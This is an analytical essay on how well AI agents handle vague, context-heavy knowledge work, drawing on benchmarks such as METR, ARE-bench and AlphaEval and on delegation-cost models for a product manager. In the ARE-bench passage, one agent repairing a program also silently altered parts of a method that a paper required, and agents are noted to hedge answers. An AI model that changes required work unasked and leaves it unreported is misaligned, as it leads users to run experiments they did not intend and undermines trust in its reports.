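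People who write grading criteria can add new ones when they see a new kind of failure, as Mercor did when agents started hedging their answers. An expert can also choose the better of two reports without giving a reason, and a developer can train a model on many such choices. These choices capture some tacit knowledge, because the expert only has to recognise good work. But they are limited to what she can recognise by reading a report, and reviewers of AI research ideas missed weaknesses that became obvious once somebody ran the experiments.

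A careful rubric can cover some requirements that users hold but don't state. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built tasks from researchers' real sessions with AI agents and found such requirements by reading the users' later complaints. They kept a requirement only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the time, and left out personal preferences. This is fair to the agents, but it means the rubrics omit some of what a client cares about, such as a chief executive's dislike of free versions.

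### Messy tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) tests how vague goals and poor feedback affect AI's performance in software work. It gives each task one point for every "messiness" factor that applies, out of 16, such as coming from real life, involving a novel situation, requiring real-time coordination or allowing irreversible mistakes. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Choosing what to build would probably score high too.

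Each extra point for messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the length of the task would predict. The researchers warn that this effect may be exaggerated because they chose factors they expected to trouble current models. Performance improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

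Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the result for the messier half should have been the headline, because those tasks are closer to real work and no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of them. That figure seems inconsistent with a 40-point rise on short messy tasks, so it probably describes longer ones. It is also from early 2025 and certainly too low for today's models. Transformer's broader point is still reasonable, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

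One small case in the 2025 paper shows the effect of context, as distinct from difficulty, more clearly than the averages do. METR gave agents some real jobs from its own code. The simplest, writing comments in ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes and an outside programmer more than an hour and a half. The models failed in all 30 attempts, although they knew the programming tools better than the outsiders did. The job was easy only for somebody who already knew the project. Much of a product manager's work is also quick only for someone with that kind of knowledge, so it can look easier to automate than it is.

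### Tasks from many occupations

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech group that collected over 60,000 ratings of AI work on more than 6,000 kinds of task from the O*NET database. Workers with experience of each task rated answers from 41 models on a scale of 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without editing it, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

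Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent at least 8, and 27 per cent got a 9. The best models had passed 70 per cent on tasks of about an hour and a half by the third quarter of 2025.

| Field | Usable without edits |
| --- | --- |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Sales | 62.6% |
| Management | 56.0% |
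| Business and finance (includes market research analysts) | 55.6% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

AI did about as well in computing as in management. If ease of checking determined how well AI does, it should have done much better in computing. But this study isn't quite a fair test of that explanation, because the models wrote answers of up to 700 words and nobody ran any code, so they didn't have the advantage of an agent that can test and fix its program.

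Mertens and colleagues also gave the models all the information they needed in the prompt, and they acknowledge that gathering it can be difficult or expensive in a real company. They had also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a language model would save less than a tenth of the time. So the study suggests that management tasks aren't especially hard for AI once somebody has written down the necessary information, but we can't tell from it how often managers could do that.

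*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this help by keeping the loose wording and unstated constraints of 94 tasks from seven companies. The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter a great deal. Average scores by field ranged from 30 for human resources to 62 for technology research, which sounds closest to market research.

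These scores are from models released around the start of 2026 and are likely to be out of date. Lu and colleagues also didn't try the same tasks with clear instructions, so we don't know how much of the shortfall comes from vagueness. (OpenAI's experiment with shortened GDPval prompts is better evidence that vagueness hurts performance.) Their survey of 27 companies that make AI products may stay relevant for longer. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their own systems, and 63 per cent had little confidence that a new model improved their product. A company without explicit criteria can't easily check AI's work because it hasn't decided what good work is, so specification and verification are less separate than they look in the table.

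*ARE-bench*, published in November 2026, tests current models on 75 real requests, each from the middle of a research project. The agent gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply and a folder of about 41 files, including old versions and failed attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement on 66.2 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9 per cent. Each task has about 16 requirements, so an agent that independently met each one 97.4 per cent of the time would also score about 66 per cent. The best agents therefore miss few requirements.

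Lin and colleagues then marked the same work in two ways. Three weaker models each passed about 69 per cent of tasks when the rubric covered only the current request and general good practice. When it also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, they passed 40.0, 31.6 and 28.4 per cent. Some drop was inevitable, since extra requirements can only lower the share of perfect results, but they also revealed differences between models that had looked almost identical.

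In one task, two agents repaired a program that had stopped working. Both repaired versions ran and would have passed a quick test. But one agent had also changed parts of the method that a paper in the folder required, so the researcher would have unknowingly run a different experiment. Quick tests can therefore mislead even in programming. The folder also contained everything the agent needed, so it isn't enough for the context to be written down. The agent has to find it and realise that it still applies.

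### When delegation saves time

A product manager doesn't need a theory of AI to decide whether to hand over a step. She can compare times. If she delegates, she always has to write instructions and check the result, and sometimes she has to redo the work. Delegation saves time if:

instruction time + checking time + (chance of failure × redoing time) < time to do it herself

All the numbers below are invented, with times in minutes.

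| | Competitor price table | Priority decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing it herself | 240 | 360 |
| Writing instructions | 15 | 150 |
| Checking | 40 | 180 |
| Chance of failure | 20% | 40% |
| Redoing it after a failure | 240 | 240 |
| Expected time if she delegates | 15 + 40 + 48 = 103 | 150 + 180 + 96 = 426 |

Delegating the price table would save her time even if the agent failed three times out of four, because she can describe the job in a paragraph and check the result by opening ten web pages.

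For the priority decision, the agent would save time only if it failed less than 12.5 per cent of the time. Even a perfect agent would save her just half an hour, because she would still have to write down what the sales team told her and what the engineers are worried about, then go through most of the same evidence to see whether she agreed with the answer. A better model would help little unless it also needed less explanation or checking. Better records would help more. If the 150 minutes of background served ten decisions instead of one, each would take 15 minutes of instruction and the total would fall to 291 minutes, which is less than 360.

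Checking time depends on who does the checking. When METR had people review the agents' code, the maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average and outside contractors took 8. The maintainers also agreed with one another much more than the contractors did. O'Reilly gives the example of the programmer Tim Bray, who read an AI-written biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have noticed. Checking may be slow and unreliable if a company gives it to its most junior employee.

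The manager also can't rely on the model to check itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites tests in which models sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones when asked to reconsider. It recommends counting these new errors as well as the corrections.

The formula assumes that she catches every failure. If she doesn't, she should add the time lost to the failures she misses. Suppose building the wrong feature would waste 1,000 hours of engineering. If delegating the decision made that mistake 1 percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be 10 hours, which is more than the six hours the decision takes her. If the agent's advice instead made the mistake 1 point less likely, it would be worth having even if it saved her no time on the decision. People are poor at choosing features, so such an improvement is possible, but nobody has measured it.

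### When one step feeds the next

The formula treats each step separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why that can give the wrong answer. In their model, a worker whose AI fails asks it to try again instead of redoing the work by hand. If it succeeds half the time, she needs two attempts on average, so:

expected time = time to prompt and check one attempt / chance of success

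The worker can also let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last one. All the steps have to succeed, but she checks once instead of three times. This is their example, with the times read as minutes:

| | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, they take 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The worker should give AI step 2 even though AI is bad at it, because keeping it would mean stopping to do step 1 by hand or to check AI's work on it.

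This depends heavily on how long the final check takes. The chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the worker has to recognise a failure roughly three times before she gets a good result. The model is based on each check taking 4 minutes, however many steps came before. If each check took more than about 9 minutes, the chain would be slower than the mixed arrangement. It could take longer if, for example, step 2 is deciding which companies count as rivals and step 3 is formatting the comparison. The worker can check the format quickly, but she can't tell from a neat table whether the choice of rivals was wrong. Chains suit work in which an early mistake visibly spoils the end result, as it often does in programming, but a market report can look fine despite one.

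The order of steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. In the budgeting company, AI can tabulate a survey, chart it and draft the summary in one run. Writing a specification is harder to hand over this way because someone has to agree terms with the lawyers partway through.

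Records of AI use fit this account. Demirer and colleagues found that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for the steps before and after. This held even when the researchers compared similar steps in different jobs. They had a language model work out the order of the steps for many occupations, but the pattern also held in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data can't rule out other explanations, such as some teams liking AI more.

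*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines what happens to the steps people keep. It assumes the qualities of all the steps multiply, as in Autor's O-ring example. When a machine takes over some steps, the worker has more time for the others. A product manager who spreads 40 hours evenly over ten steps has 4 hours for each. If AI does five of them, she has 8 hours for each of the other five.

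She will then probably do the remaining steps better, so a machine has to be better still to replace her at them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a company can't decide on automation one step at a time and may need to automate several steps together or none. Demirer and colleagues explain why AI can end up with a step it does badly, whereas Gans and Goldfarb give a reason for people to keep the steps that limit the whole. Which of these effects matters more probably depends on whether a final check can catch the mistakes.

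### Is judgement a lasting limit?

People who doubt that AI can do product management usually say it lacks judgement. Judgement may be a permanent difference between people and AI, or it may just be a name for the parts of the work that nobody has specified yet.

There is a good case for the second view. The list of tasks that economists thought computers couldn't do in 2003 has been shrinking since. AI improved as quickly on METR's messy tasks as on the tidy ones. Much of what people in a company call judgement is knowledge that somebody could write down, such as which customers complain loudly but never leave. Even values can be made explicit. An agent could ask the credit union's managers to choose between the two prices for shared accounts, estimate from their answer what each extra couple is worth to them, and apply that figure to the next fifty decisions.

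The case for a lasting limit starts from the same question. If the managers haven't yet decided what an extra couple is worth, whoever answers is deciding what the credit union wants, not reporting it. A commenter on *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* makes a related point about choosing the best fridge according to one's own long-term values. Nobody has defined that problem precisely enough for an answer to be checked, even with a lot of computing, and more training doesn't obviously help. Big product decisions are also rare and different from one another, so there are few past cases to learn from, and the company never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

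I think each side is right about a different part of the job. Companies can make unwritten knowledge less of a limit by recording more of it, and better agents can do the same by asking for it. Forecasts should improve wherever there are past results to learn from. But an AI that was good at deciding what the company wants would still need somebody to give it the authority to decide. Those decisions may take only a few hours of a product manager's month, and in many companies her boss makes them.
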